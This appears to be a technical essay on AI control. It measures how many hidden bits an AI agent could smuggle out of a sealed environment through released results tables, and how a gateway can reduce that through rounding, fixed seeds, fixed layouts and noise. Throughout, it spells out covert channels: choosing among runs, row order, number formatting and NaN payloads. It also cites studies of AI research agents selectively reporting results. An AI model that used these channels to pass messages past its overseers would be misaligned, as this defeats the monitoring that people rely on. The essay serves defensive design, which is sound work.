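To imitate honest results exactly, a sender must know their exact distribution. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, says that nobody knows this distribution exactly for digital media like photographs, so every practical scheme for hiding messages in them is imperfect. With an imperfect scheme, the amount a sender can hide without detection grows only with the square root of the amount of data, a result called the square root law.

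In Ker's simple version, m of n independent binary digits carry a message. Each of these m digits is a one with probability q, which differs slightly from the probability p for the other digits. The message shifts the expected number of ones by m × |q − p|, while chance alone moves the count by an amount proportional to √n. As n grows, a checker can detect the message almost every time if m grows faster than √n, but every possible checker becomes unreliable if m grows more slowly. Under this law, if 40 numbers could safely hide 20 bits, 4,000 numbers could hide about 200 bits instead of 2,000.

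According to Ker, an experimental study in 2004 suggested that capacity grows more slowly than the amount of data, the square root conjecture followed in 2005, and the first proof came in 2006. Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and colleagues adapted the result from sets of files to a single file and tested it on three real hiding methods in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008). Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended the proof to data in which each item depends on the one before in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009). All of these results assume that the sender's imitation stays imperfect. Ker found a parallel law for checkers who also have imperfect knowledge of honest data in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010).

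A gateway's designer shouldn't rely on the square root law, because it doesn't hold for every kind of sender. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a sender who can write the data itself can break the law and hide an amount proportional to n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) traces the disagreement between the square-root and linear results to different views of which hiding methods are realistic. For simple sources of data, *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that the hidden bits per item can approach the entropy even if the sender doesn't know the distribution in advance.

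Test scores are also much simpler than photographs. If the questions are independent and equally difficult, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, which depends only on the number of questions and the model's true accuracy. Real questions vary in difficulty, but an agent that can run the test repeatedly can measure how this changes the distribution, and it may then know the distribution of honest scores better than the checker does.

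Finally, someone may notice a strange pattern only after the release, when the recipient already has the message. An agent that needs to send only one message and doesn't mind being discovered can use the full log₂(R/Δ + 1) bits per number. The entropy limit is useful only if someone compares the results with the expected distribution before release, or if the agent will avoid anything that might expose it later.

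### Bits against variance

The entropy given by the formula also falls by one bit each time Δ doubles. The table lists this entropy alongside the variance that rounding adds, for a normal distribution. The direct calculations sum over the rounding intervals and don't assume that Δ is small. Some of their results are ranges because they depend on whether the mean lies on a permitted value or halfway between two.

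| Δ/σ | Bits, from the formula | Bits, calculated directly | Added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.37 | 5.37 | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.05 | 3.06 | 2% |
| 1 | 2.05 | 2.10 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.24 to 1.27 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.31 to 1.00 | formula fails |

The entropy formula slightly underestimates the bits once Δ is close to σ, so the direct calculation is the more cautious choice. For the 40 accuracies, the direct calculation gives 104 bits instead of 103 with rounding to 1 point, and 68 instead of 63 with rounding to 2 points.

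When Δ is several times σ, the formula fails because the density changes a great deal within a single rounding interval. Suppose the gateway rounds accuracies to the nearest 5 points. If a model's true accuracy is 70 percent, its score has a 91.6 percent chance of falling between 67.5 and 72.5 and going out as 70. The chances of 65 and 75 are about 4.2 percent each. The entropy is

0.916 × 0.127 + 2 × 0.042 × 4.56 = 0.50 bits,

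where 0.127 and 4.56 are the values of −log₂ p for the two probabilities. A model with a true accuracy of 72.5 percent is equally likely to go out as 70 or 75, which gives 1 bit. The formula gives about a quarter of a bit for both models. At 10 points, it gives a negative number of bits, which is impossible, while the correct answer is nearly zero for a model at 70 percent and still 1 bit for a model at 75.

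Massey's bound and the simple count of values both remain valid in such cases. For rounding to 5 points, Massey's bound gives 0.76 bits for the model at 70 percent and 1.25 bits for the model at 72.5 percent. An agent that ignores the honest distribution can choose among 21 multiples of 5, which is 4.39 bits per accuracy and 176 bits for the table. Very coarse rounding therefore limits such an agent much less than one would expect from the entropy figures.

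### Could another format do better?

A gateway could replace rounding with another format, such as bands of unequal width or a single code for several results. Rate-distortion theory sets a minimum for all of them. Suppose the results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the reader must be able to reconstruct each one with a mean squared error of at most D. The report then has to convey at least

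½ log₂(σ²/D) bits

per result on average. If D is as large as σ², the minimum is zero, because the reader can simply guess the mean every time.

The bound follows from differential entropy. Before the report arrives, the result has a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Afterwards, the reader's estimate still has an error with variance D. A normal distribution has the highest differential entropy for a given variance, so the error's entropy is at most ½ log₂(2πeD). The report must therefore carry at least the difference, ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits.

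Rounding gives D = Δ²/12. With this value of D, the entropy of a finely rounded result is

H ≈ ½ log₂(σ²/D) + ½ log₂(πe/6),

and the second term is about 0.25 bits. *A Theoretical Framework for Rate-Distortion Limits in Learned Image Compression* attributes the gap to the shape of the error, since rounding errors have an even spread while the ideal error is normal. Gish and Pierce showed in 1968 that fine rounding lies about a quarter of a bit above Shannon's lower bound whatever the distribution of the results. *Scalar Quantization for Audio Data Coding* (2008) says that Koshelev had already found the underlying estimate.

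The audio paper also checks this numerically. For a normal distribution and a mean squared error of 0.01, it gives 3.33 bits per value for the best possible method and 3.58 for the best method that treats each value separately. For a distribution with a sharp peak and long tails, the figures at the same error are 1.50 and 1.61 bits. The second gap is smaller because 0.01 is not yet a fine enough resolution for this distribution.

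No equally accurate format can therefore let out far fewer bits than rounding. Rounded to 1 point, the 40 accuracies have an entropy of 103 bits, and the minimum for the same accuracy is 93. Getting close to that minimum would require encoding many results together, so people would have to decode the table before they could read it. To let out much less than 93 bits, a gateway has to release less accurate results or fewer of them.

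The bound also means that useful results always leave some room for a message. If a format lets honest results vary enough to convey 93 bits, an agent that controls the results can use that variation to send 93 bits of its own. Keeping the loss to 1 percent requires at least 3.3 bits per result, and each further fourfold reduction in the loss requires another bit.

Much of that room consists of sampling error, which readers don't need. Take the case in which the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, including 1.45 points of sampling error. The variance of the true accuracies is 25 − 2.1 = 22.9, and the standard formula for a signal with normal noise gives

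½ log₂(1 + 22.9/2.1) = 1.79 bits

of information about the true accuracy in each score. The rounded score has an entropy of 4.37 bits, so the other 2.58 bits reflect only which questions happened to be on the test. A longer test would not remove this room if the gateway kept the rounding unit in proportion to σ. With 4,000 questions and a rounding unit of half a point, each score would contain 2.74 bits about the true accuracy and still have 2.58 bits of sampling error.

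## What can the choice of runs, rows and formats carry?

If the gateway recomputes every accuracy, the agent can't falsify a number. But it may be able to train each configuration several times with different seeds and submit only one of the runs, and its choice of run can carry a message.

### Choosing among honest runs

An agent that chooses one of K runs can convey at most log₂ K bits by its choice, however many digits the gateway lets through. Two runs allow one bit, four allow two and eight allow three, so each extra bit conveyed by a number doubles the computing needed. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) proved in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that this exponential growth is unavoidable for a sender who knows only what it learns about honest messages by sampling them.

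The recipient sees only the score, so two runs with the same reported score count as one option. Rounding makes ties more common. In the example with 40 configurations, two runs of the same configuration round to the same whole percentage about 19 percent of the time, and eight runs produce only 4.4 different percentages on average. The table gives the ceiling for all 40 rows.

| Runs per row | Total runs | Bits from selection, unrounded | Bits from selection, rounded to 1 point |
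|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 34 |
| 4 | 160 | 80 | 64 |
| 8 | 320 | 120 | 86 |
| 16 | 640 | 160 | 101 |
| 64 | 2,560 | 240 | 117 |

The last column assumes a true accuracy of 70 percent and runs that scatter by the full sampling error of 1.45 points. Runs scored on the same questions usually differ by less, which would lower the figures. With 64 runs per row, an agent whose scores must look honest can send at most 104 bits, which is below the ceiling, because reaching the ceiling would mean reporting unusually high and low runs too often.

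Rounding therefore does little to limit an agent with two runs per row, which can still pass 34 of the 40 bits. It is more effective when the agent has many runs to choose from. With a thousand runs per row, the agent could pass 10 bits per number without rounding but only about 3.4 with it, because even the most extreme of the thousand results would usually lie within 5 points of the average.

The amount of data that can pass also depends on whether the agent can choose a run separately for each row. With 320 runs, eight for each of 40 configurations, separate choices carry up to 120 bits before rounding. If the gateway assigns one seed to each batch of 40 runs and accepts only complete batches, the same runs make eight tables, and choosing one of them carries 3 bits.

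### Selective reporting

Scientists have long studied the same freedom as a source of error, without any hidden message. A researcher who tries several analyses and reports the most striking one will tend to overstate the effect. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, showed that the average error this causes is at most

σ√(2I),

where I is the amount of information that the choice contains about the chance errors in the results. The formula uses natural logarithms, so one bit counts as 0.69. Picking the highest of m equally good results gives I = ln m. For eight runs the bound is 2.04σ, or 3.0 points in the example, and the true average overstatement is about 2.1 points.

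When an agent chooses among K options, the information its choice contains about chance errors and the information it contains about a secret can't add up to more than log₂ K bits. An agent that always reports its best run therefore can't also use that choice to send a message, and it can't inflate its scores if it uses all log₂ K bits for a message. Reducing K limits both score inflation and hidden messages, so a laboratory has a reason to reduce it even if it trusts the agent.

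AI research systems already select results in this way. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source programs that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave each system's selection step five candidate experiments, ranked by their training and validation results. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Agent Laboratory chose that candidate 78.5 percent of the time before the reversal and 43.5 percent after. The AI Scientist v2 chose it 82 percent of the time before and 31.5 percent after. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 also chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results 49 percent of the time, which it had never done before.

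People also choose which results to report. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

Selection is hard to detect afterwards. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether research projects contained it. With only the finished paper, the model was right 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Access to the logs and code raised this to 70 percent, but the model still missed a third of the cases. An agent that hid its selection on purpose would presumably be harder to catch, so limiting the number of runs is safer than looking for signs of selection.

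Changing the analysis is much cheaper than training another model. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. She used 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question, treatment of outliers and other settings. The results ranged from strong drift towards the number to strong drift away from it. Choosing one of 2,430 analyses can convey 11.2 bits, and in this kind of experiment another analysis takes seconds and costs pennies. If the released table names the settings, all 11.2 bits can pass however coarsely the results are rounded.

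Checking that each analysis is sound doesn't remove this freedom. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. They collected 4,946 runs on three datasets, and an AI auditor approved 3,303 of them. The approved analyses still produced different results, and on one dataset they differed even in the direction of the effect. Analysts encouraged to search for support for the hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those told that the hypothesis was implausible.

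A gateway also can't easily count the options after the work is done. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) proposes a way to audit such choices one by one. It notes that about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran and colleagues recovered from their analysts' work didn't fit the categories prepared for them. A laboratory that wants a definite value for K has to list the permitted analyses before the agent starts.

### Limiting the number of runs

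One way to bound the channel is to log every run. A system outside the agent's control, such as the one that allocates processors, has to keep the log and include runs that failed or stopped early. Otherwise the agent could abandon any run whose early results didn't suit its message, and that run wouldn't be counted. If the log lists at most K runs for a row, choosing among them adds at most log₂ K bits to that row.

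Fixing the seeds at the gateway can bring K down to one. This works only if the other settings are fixed too, because changing a learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0010001 can alter a result as much as a new seed does. Vaccaro proposes a preregistration form that covers all of this for experiments on AI agents. Before collecting any data, researchers would publicly commit to their methods, including the exact model version, seeds, limits on retries and full prompts, and report how many prompts and models they had already tried. A gateway should draw the seeds only after it has stored the plan, because an agent that knew them earlier could try several plans and register the one with the most useful result.

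Reporting every run also removes the choice, but eight runs per row would mean 320 numbers rather than 40. The gateway can instead release the average of each row's eight runs, which is more precise than any single run. The number of runs has to be fixed in advance, or the agent could stop when the average reached a convenient value.

Some remedies for selective reporting would create new channels in a sealed environment. Luo and colleagues want journals to require complete logs and code, and Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the full range of analyses and the prompts. Logs and prompts can carry far more hidden information than a results table. Auditors should therefore read them inside the environment and release only a short verdict.

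### Rows, order and format

Even with one run per configuration, the agent may be able to choose which results to include. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 rows out of 20, so the choice can carry up to 17.5 bits. Ten labelled rows can appear in 3,628,800 orders, which allows another 21.8 bits. For 40 rows, the order alone can carry 159 bits, more than the 104 bits that the rounded accuracies can carry when the agent has to look honest.

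Even when rows are sorted by score, their order can carry information, because rounding creates ties. Suppose ten configurations round to 70 percent, nine each to 69 and 71, four each to 68 and 72, and two each to 67 and 73. The tied rows can be arranged in enough different orders to carry about 70 bits. If the gateway sorts by the unrounded scores instead, the order shows which of the tied configurations did better, which restores some of the information that rounding removed.

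The way a number is written can also carry information. A program may vary the trailing zeros, units or exponent, printing the same accuracy as 70, 70.0, 0.70 or 7.0e1. If a gateway accepted all four, each number could carry two extra bits, for a total of 80 in the table. The usual 64-bit format also distinguishes 0 from −0, and many programs round a difference of −0.3 to −0, which shows that the difference was negative.

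Binary files can carry even more hidden data. The 64-bit floating-point format reserves nearly 2^53 different patterns for "not a number", the usual marker for a failed calculation. Most programs treat these patterns the same way, so a single empty cell could carry almost 53 bits.

A gateway can close all these channels by writing the table itself instead of editing the agent's file. It reads each value, converts it to a whole number of rounding units and puts it in a layout fixed before the experiment. The layout should specify:

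- which rows and columns appear, including those for failed runs
- the order of the rows, for example by a configuration number that the gateway assigns
- the unit, the number of decimals and a single way to write zero
- one mark for every kind of missing value

The agent's own row names must also be removed, since free text can carry far more than the numbers beside it. Once the layout is fixed, only the values can vary. With 101 whole percentages and a mark for missing results, each cell has 102 possible contents, so 40 rows can carry at most 267 bits, one more than before.

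### Several figures about the same result

That calculation works for a table with one number per experiment. When several numbers describe the same data, a reader can combine their rounding intervals.

Suppose a table reports that 12 training runs took 850 hours in total, rounded to the nearest 10, and 70 hours each on average, rounded to the nearest hour. The rounded total means the runs took between 845 and 855 hours. The rounded average means each run took between 69.5 and 70.5 hours on average, which puts the total between 834 and 846. Only totals between 845 and 846 fit both, so the exact average must be between 70.42 and 70.50 hours, a range one-twelfth as wide as the one-hour rounding unit.

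Most pairs reveal less. With 840 and 70, for example, the range for the average shrinks only from 1 hour to 0.83. The added capacity depends on how many pairs can occur. If the average lies between 0 and 100 hours, there are 101 possible averages but 221 possible pairs, so reporting the total as well raises the ceiling from 6.66 to 7.79 bits. Summing the separate ceilings would give 13.6 bits, which is correct only if the agent can write the two figures independently.

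The gateway can avoid the extra bits by calculating the total from the rounded average, as 12 × 70 = 840. In general, if the gateway calculates a number by a fixed formula from figures already in the table, those figures determine its value. Adding the number therefore doesn't change how many tables are possible, so the residual capacity stays the same.

The drawback is some loss of accuracy, since the derived total can be up to 6 hours from the true one, compared with 5 if the gateway rounds the true total. The usual advice is therefore to round only at the end, and *Rounding Numbers and Percentages for Reporting in Text*, a US standard for education statistics, requires this for sums. A gateway should still follow this advice when it releases only the final figure. When it also releases the inputs, deriving the final figure from the rounded inputs often loses very little accuracy. The average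 of 40 accuracies, each rounded to the nearest point, typically differs from the true average by about 0.05 points.

Statistical offices have learned that overlapping figures can reveal exact counts despite rounding. In the 2021 Canadian census, most published counts were multiples of 5, each less than 5 away from the true count, but the population of each area was exact. West, Vecna and Chowdhury (2023), in *Random (Un)rounding*, give an invented example of an area with 48 people and three age groups, each with a published count of 20. Each true count must be between 16 and 24, so the three can add up to 48 only if all are 16. The researchers recovered 624 exact values from the real census in similar ways.

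Exact group counts can sometimes be recovered without an exact total. Suppose rounding changes each number by at most 4, and a published total of 60 covers four groups, each with a published count of 20. The true total is at most 64, and each group has at least 16 people. Four groups of 16 already add up to 64, so every group must have exactly 16.

An exact average can undo the rounding of counts in the same way. sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, a chapter of a European handbook on protecting confidential statistics, gives an example of two groups with published counts of 9 and 14 and a published total of 19. Each figure is within 2 of the true count. Six combinations of true counts would fit, but only 8, 12 and 20 also agree with the exact average ages in the table. The handbook's remedy is to calculate the averages with the altered counts, which again derives one figure from others already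 public.

A gateway can check for such overlaps before releasing a table. Kirkendall, Lu and colleagues (2001), in *Disclosure Auditing in Rounded Tables*, treat every rounded figure as an interval and add the known relationships, such as which entries make up a total. Standard optimisation software then finds the smallest and largest value each hidden number could have. In one US table of energy spending, a withheld figure could have been anything from 21 to 34 million dollars after allowing for rounding, although subtraction alone seemed to give exactly 28 million. The gateway can use the same check to find results that readers could work out more precisely than the rounding unit is supposed to allow.

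### Tables that no longer add up

Rounding entries and totals separately can also produce tables that look wrong. *Experiments with Controlled Rounding for Statistical Disclosure Control in Tabular Data* (Fischetti and Salazar-González, 1998) uses a table of business investment in three regions, rounded to multiples of 5. One row shows the problem and two possible repairs.

| Method | Region A | Region B | Region C | Total |
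|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 17 | 32 | 12 | 61 |
| Every figure rounded to the nearest 5 | 15 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Total calculated from rounded entries | 15 | 30 | 10 | 55 |
| Controlled rounding | 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 |

Statistical offices often leave the mismatch and explain it in a footnote. Eurostat's *Communicating non-additivity of tables protected by the CKM* (2025) recommends this for a related method that adds small random changes to counts, because calculating the totals first keeps their errors small. At a gateway, however, the separate total can carry extra information. If the three entries are 15, 30 and 10, the rounded total could be 50, 55 or 60, which allows up to 1.58 bits. With 40 entries, it could have 41 values, which allows up to 5.4 bits. This is small compared with the table's 266 bits, but a table with many subtotals would have many such figures.

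Calculating the total from the rounded entries removes those bits, but 55 is 6 away from the true total. Controlled rounding avoids both problems by moving each entry to the multiple just above or just below it, chosen so that all the sums still work, and leaving exact multiples unchanged. Readers can then calculate the total from the entries, so it adds no information, and it is still within one rounding unit of the true value.

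Controlled rounding does not always take an entry to the nearest multiple, as Sande (2005) points out in *Guaranteed Controlled Rounding for Many Totals in Multi-way and Hierarchical Tables*. In the example, 12 becomes 15 instead of 10. An entry can be off by almost a whole rounding unit instead of at most half of one, so the method suits tables whose sums matter, such as counts of errors by type, but not a list of separate accuracies, which has no total that anyone needs.

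A table with rows and columns can always be rounded so that its entries still add up to its rounded totals. *Unbiased Matrix Rounding*, by Doerr, Friedrich and colleagues, gives a fast method that keeps the error of every row, column and grand total below one rounding unit. Adding a third dimension, such as configurations by type of question by seed, can make this impossible, and finding the best solution becomes very hard in general. Fischetti and Salazar-González found that tables with four dimensions often had no solution, but they could solve every case they tried by letting some entries move a little further from their original values.

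Controlled rounding also introduces a choice, because several versions of a table may be valid. Suppose three types of error each account for a third of a model's mistakes. Rounded to whole percentages, the shares add up to 99, so one of them has to become 34. An agent that could choose which one could send another 1.58 bits. The gateway should make that choice by a fixed rule, such as raising the first tied entry in the fixed row order.

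The rule also has to cover how the agent requests the table. Statistics Canada runs a system that applies controlled rounding to tables for outside researchers, and the agency warns that listing sex before marital status may give different rounded results than the reverse order. An agent that can list three variables in any order has six possible requests, which could carry up to 2.6 bits unless the gateway puts the variables in a standard order before rounding.

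## Do random rounding and added noise remove more than plain rounding?

For the same loss of accuracy, added noise removes only about a quarter of a bit more from each number than plain rounding does, and random rounding removes less. With plain rounding, an agent that knows the rule can predict the value the gateway will release, so it can be sure that its message arrives intact. The gateway could remove that certainty by making part of each released number random.

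### Random rounding

Random rounding moves a result up or down by chance, with probabilities that keep its expected value unchanged. For example, with a rounding unit of 1 point, plain rounding always turns an accuracy of 70.4 percent into 70. With random rounding, the gateway releases 71 with probability 0.4 and 70 with probability 0.6, because 70.4 lies 0.4 of the way from 70 to 71. The average is then 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 71 = 70.4.

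The errors are larger, though. If a result lies a fraction f of the way between two permitted values, the error is −fΔ with probability 1 − f and (1 − f)Δ with probability f. Its average is zero and its variance is

(1 − f)f²Δ² + f(1 − f)²Δ² = f(1 − f)Δ².

Random rounding adds no variance to a result that already equals a permitted value and Δ²/4 to one halfway between two. If results are equally likely to fall anywhere between two permitted values, the average is Δ²/6, twice the Δ²/12 of plain rounding. For the 40 accuracies, random rounding to whole points adds 8 percent to the variance, compared with 4 percent for plain rounding.

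Random rounding adds error without lowering the worst-case capacity, because it doesn't change values that are already permitted. An agent that can write any figure can write all 40 as whole percentages, which pass through unchanged, so the ceiling stays at 266 bits. To match the error of plain rounding, the gateway would have to reduce the rounding unit to about 0.7 points, which would raise the ceiling to 286 bits.

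A gateway that sees the unrounded figures could detect this trick. Only about one in ten scores on 1,000 questions is a whole-number percentage, so a table with 40 of them would be an obvious sign of manipulation.

If an agent can only choose among honest runs, random rounding can let through less information than plain rounding or more, depending on the scores. If two runs score 70.0 and 70.5, plain rounding reports them as 70 and 71, so the choice between them can carry one bit. Random rounding reports the second run as 70 half the time, so the choice can carry at most 0.32 bits on average. If the scores are 70.0 and 70.4, plain rounding reports both as 70 and the choice carries no information. Random rounding sometimes reports the 70.4 as 71, which can only come from the second run, so the choice can carry up to 0.25 bits.

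### Why the noise must not change between releases

Random rounding also fails if the gateway makes a new draw each time it releases the same figure. The average of 400 releases of the 70.4 percent score would be within 0.05 points of 70.4 about 96 percent of the time. The recipient could then recover the tenths digit, and the score could carry nearly 10 bits instead of 6.66.

New Zealand's official statistics use random rounding that readers can't average away. According to the government's data site, data.govt.nz, random rounding to base 3 turns every count in a table into a multiple of 3 "in a consistent manner". To keep its expected value, a count of 4 must become 3 with probability two thirds and 6 with probability one third. If each release used a new draw, the average of the published counts would settle near 4. If the draw for that count never changes, a reader learns no more from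 a hundred copies of the table than from one, and a published 3 could stand for any count from 1 to 5. Small counts need caution, according to the site, because changing a 1 to a 3 is a 200 percent change, while changing 1,001 to 1,002 is only a 0.1 percent change.

A gateway can store each draw, or calculate it from a secret key and an identifier for the result. The identifier has to come from the gateway's own log, because otherwise an agent could submit one result under several names and get several draws. The same precaution applies to every kind of added noise.

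### Adding noise

In subtractive dither, the gateway draws an offset between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, with every value equally likely. It adds the offset to the result, rounds, and subtracts the offset. With an offset of 0.3, a score of 70.4 becomes 70.7, rounds to 71 and is reported as 70.7. The final error is evenly spread between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 whatever the score was, so its variance is Δ²/12, the same as for plain rounding.

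The capacity of a channel with added noise is the differential entropy of the output minus that of the noise, for the sender's best choice of inputs. If the gateway accepts results in a range of width A, the outputs cover a range of width A + Δ and have a differential entropy of at most log₂(A + Δ). The noise has a differential entropy of log₂ Δ. The capacity is therefore at most

log₂(A + Δ) − log₂ Δ = log₂(1 + A/Δ).

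When A is a whole multiple of Δ, an agent can reach this limit by using only multiples of Δ. The noise never moves a value by more than half a unit, so the recipient can undo it by rounding. For accuracies from 0 to 100 and a unit of 1 point, the capacity is log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits, the same as with plain rounding.

Normally distributed noise does slightly better. Shannon showed that if the sender's values have variance P and the noise has variance N, the capacity is

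½ log₂(1 + P/N).

The output has variance P + N, so its differential entropy is at most ½ log₂[2πe(P + N)]. Subtracting the noise's entropy, ½ log₂(2πeN), gives the formula.

Added noise with variance N = Δ²/12 has the same mean squared error as plain rounding to unit Δ. If Δ = σ and P = σ², the capacity with noise is ½ log₂ 13, or 1.85 bits. Plain rounding leaves an entropy of 2.10 bits, so noise removes 0.25 bits more at the same error. The difference is about the same for smaller units, and it matches the gap between rounding and the rate-distortion minimum.

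The table compares the methods for the 40 accuracies. Each adds about 4 percent to the variance.

| Method | Setting | Bits, any value from 0 to 100 | Bits, honest distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | unit of 1 point | 266 | 104 |
| Subtractive dither | unit of 1 point | 266 | 104 |
| Random rounding | unit of 0.7 points | 286 | 125 |
| Normal noise | standard deviation of 0.29 points | 256 | 94 |

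Shannon's capacity is a limit that senders approach only over long series of numbers, using some of the capacity to correct errors. In a single table of 40 numbers with normal noise, an agent would send somewhat less than the last row shows.

Noise has a clearer advantage over rounding when the goal is to remove nearly all the hidden information. Rounding to 5 points leaves 0.5 bits for a model with a true accuracy of 70 percent but 1 bit for one at 72.5 percent. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.44 points has the same nominal error variance (25/12) and leaves 0.5 bits for both. Against an agent that ignores the honest distribution, noise again removes only slightly more, leaving about 165 bits in the table compared with 176 for rounding.

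With unrounded noise, unlike plain rounding, the ceiling holds only if the agent can't predict the noise. The released numbers can have as many digits as the computer prints, and an agent that could predict the noise would subtract it in advance and use every digit.

### The hider and the sanitizer

These limits assume that the agent can choose any value in a range, or any value that fits the honest distribution. Pierre Moulin and Joseph O'Sullivan instead analysed a game that limits how much each side may change the data. A hider starts with honest numbers and may alter them by a mean squared amount of at most D₁. A sanitizer, who doesn't know the secret key that the hider shares with the recipient, then tries to destroy the message with further changes of at most D₂. Harmsen and Pearlman mention earlier results of this kind, but they don't limit the hider's changes in their own model, because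 they treat capacity as a property of the channel and the checker alone.

For normally distributed data and changes that are small compared with their natural spread, the sanitizer can do little better than add normal noise. The capacity is then about

½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂)

bits per number. This is Shannon's formula with the hider's changes as the signal and the sanitizer's as the noise. The honest numbers don't act as extra noise, even though the recipient has never seen them, because the hider knows them and can allow for them.

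Suppose again that the agent can change the 40 accuracies by a root-mean-square amount of half a point, so that D₁ is 0.25.

| Standard deviation of the gateway's noise | Added variance | Bits per accuracy | Bits for the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 points | 4% | 1.00 | 40 |
| 0.5 points | 12% | 0.50 | 20 |
| 1 point | 48% | 0.16 | 6 |

Plain rounding to 1 point, which adds as much error as the noise in the top row, limited the same agent to 43 bits. The two methods again have nearly equal limits.

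The capacity depends only on the ratio of D₁ to D₂, so halving D₁ lowers it as much as doubling D₂. Doubling the noise variance makes every result less accurate, whereas the gateway can reduce D₁ without any statistical loss by recomputing scores and fixing seeds in advance. Noise alone can't bring the capacity to zero. A sanitizer could do so by releasing the same number every time, if it were allowed to make changes as large as the data's whole variation, but then the reader would learn nothing about the experiment.

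### Hidden marks in numeric tables

Some experimental evidence comes from research on watermarks, which are statistical signals that a dataset's owner hides in the data to recognise copies later. Researchers test whether watermarks survive rounding and noise, which a hidden message from an agent would also have to survive.

*Watermarking Generative Tabular Data* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to mark a table. The owner divides the range of possible fractional parts into narrow intervals, secretly chooses half of them, and moves every number into a chosen interval. In an unmarked table, only about half the numbers would lie in chosen intervals. With m chosen intervals, no number moves by more than 1/m.

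If the added noise is much wider than an interval, a marked number is about equally likely to fall inside or outside the chosen set, like an unmarked number. He et al. could still detect the mark after noise had altered about 95 percent of the numbers, but this worked because the other 5 percent were untouched, whereas a gateway would alter every number.

Ngo, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive and Robust Watermark for Generative Tabular Data*, proved a theorem about a similar mark under truncation, which cuts digits off and so always rounds towards the lower permitted value. A truncated number stays in its interval only if that permitted value lies in the same interval. With b intervals and p decimal places, the theorem gives the probability of leaving as

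((b − 1)/b)^(10^p) + (cb − j + 1)/b,

where c is a permitted value in the j-th interval. The first term covers intervals that contain no permitted value, which every number leaves. The second covers numbers that lie below the permitted value in their own interval. Narrow intervals change the data less, but the mark is then easier to destroy.

With 1,000 intervals and two decimal places, the permitted values fall on the lower edges of intervals, so the second term is zero and the first is 0.90. The proof assumes that intervals are at least as wide as the rounding unit. These are narrower, but a direct count gives the same answer. Only one interval in ten contains a two-decimal value, so rounding moves nine numbers in ten out of their interval. Half of those land in another chosen interval by chance, which leaves about 55 percent in chosen intervals, compared with 50 percent in an unmarked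 table.

That excess would be only 0.6 standard deviations in a column of 40 numbers, but 14 in a column of 20,000. The calculation may overstate the reliability of He and colleagues' test, which assumes smoothly distributed data, because truncation leaves only 100 different fractional parts. The share of these in the chosen intervals could easily differ from half by 5 percentage points by chance, even in an unmarked table.

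Ngo and colleagues also compared four marks on artificial versions of four datasets: house prices in Boston, house prices in California, incomes from the US census, and diseased trees in satellite images. After truncation to two decimals, their own mark had average p-values of 0.021 or less on all four datasets, below their detection threshold of 0.05. The average p-values for RINTAW and the mark of He and colleagues were below the threshold on every dataset except the trees, and those for TabularMark were below it only on the California prices. The mark of Ngo and colleagues raised the error of a model that predicts California house prices by 0.09 percent and did not change results on the other datasets to three decimals.

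Some of these detections may be false alarms. The published detection procedure tries one pair of columns after another and stops at the first p-value of 0.05 or less, without correcting for the number of attempts. On an unmarked table, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one such value 64 percent of the time. False alarms seem to have occurred in the noise tests, where Ngo and colleagues added normal noise to the numeric columns. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, about a thousand times the width of an interval. By their own theory, this should have erased the mark, but the average p-values were between 0.014 and 0.018.

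The tests in *Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) are more informative because most of the detectors were calibrated on unmarked tables. The paper compares five marks on five datasets, using 5,000 rows at a time. Each score is the number of standard deviations by which a table's result exceeds the value expected without a mark, and a score above 6 counts as a detection. The table gives the results for Magic, a set of simulated telescope readings with ten continuous columns.

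| Mark | No change | First significant digit only | Ten levels per column | Noise of 0.1 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval mark of He and colleagues | 172.2 | 14.7 | 47.3 | 1.1 |
| TabularMark | 22.0 | 13.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| MUSE | 35.3 | 20.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| TabWak | 19.8 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| TAB-DRW | 61.4 | 52.6 | 45.1 | 40.7 |

TAB-DRW, the paper's new method, spreads its signal over many columns of each row. Cutting every number to one significant digit, which is far coarser than anything a gateway would normally do, lowered this watermark's score by only 14 percent. The score fell further on a dataset of bean measurements, from 85 to 42, but stayed far above the threshold. Across all five datasets, the watermark lowered four measures of data quality, each on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most about 0.01.

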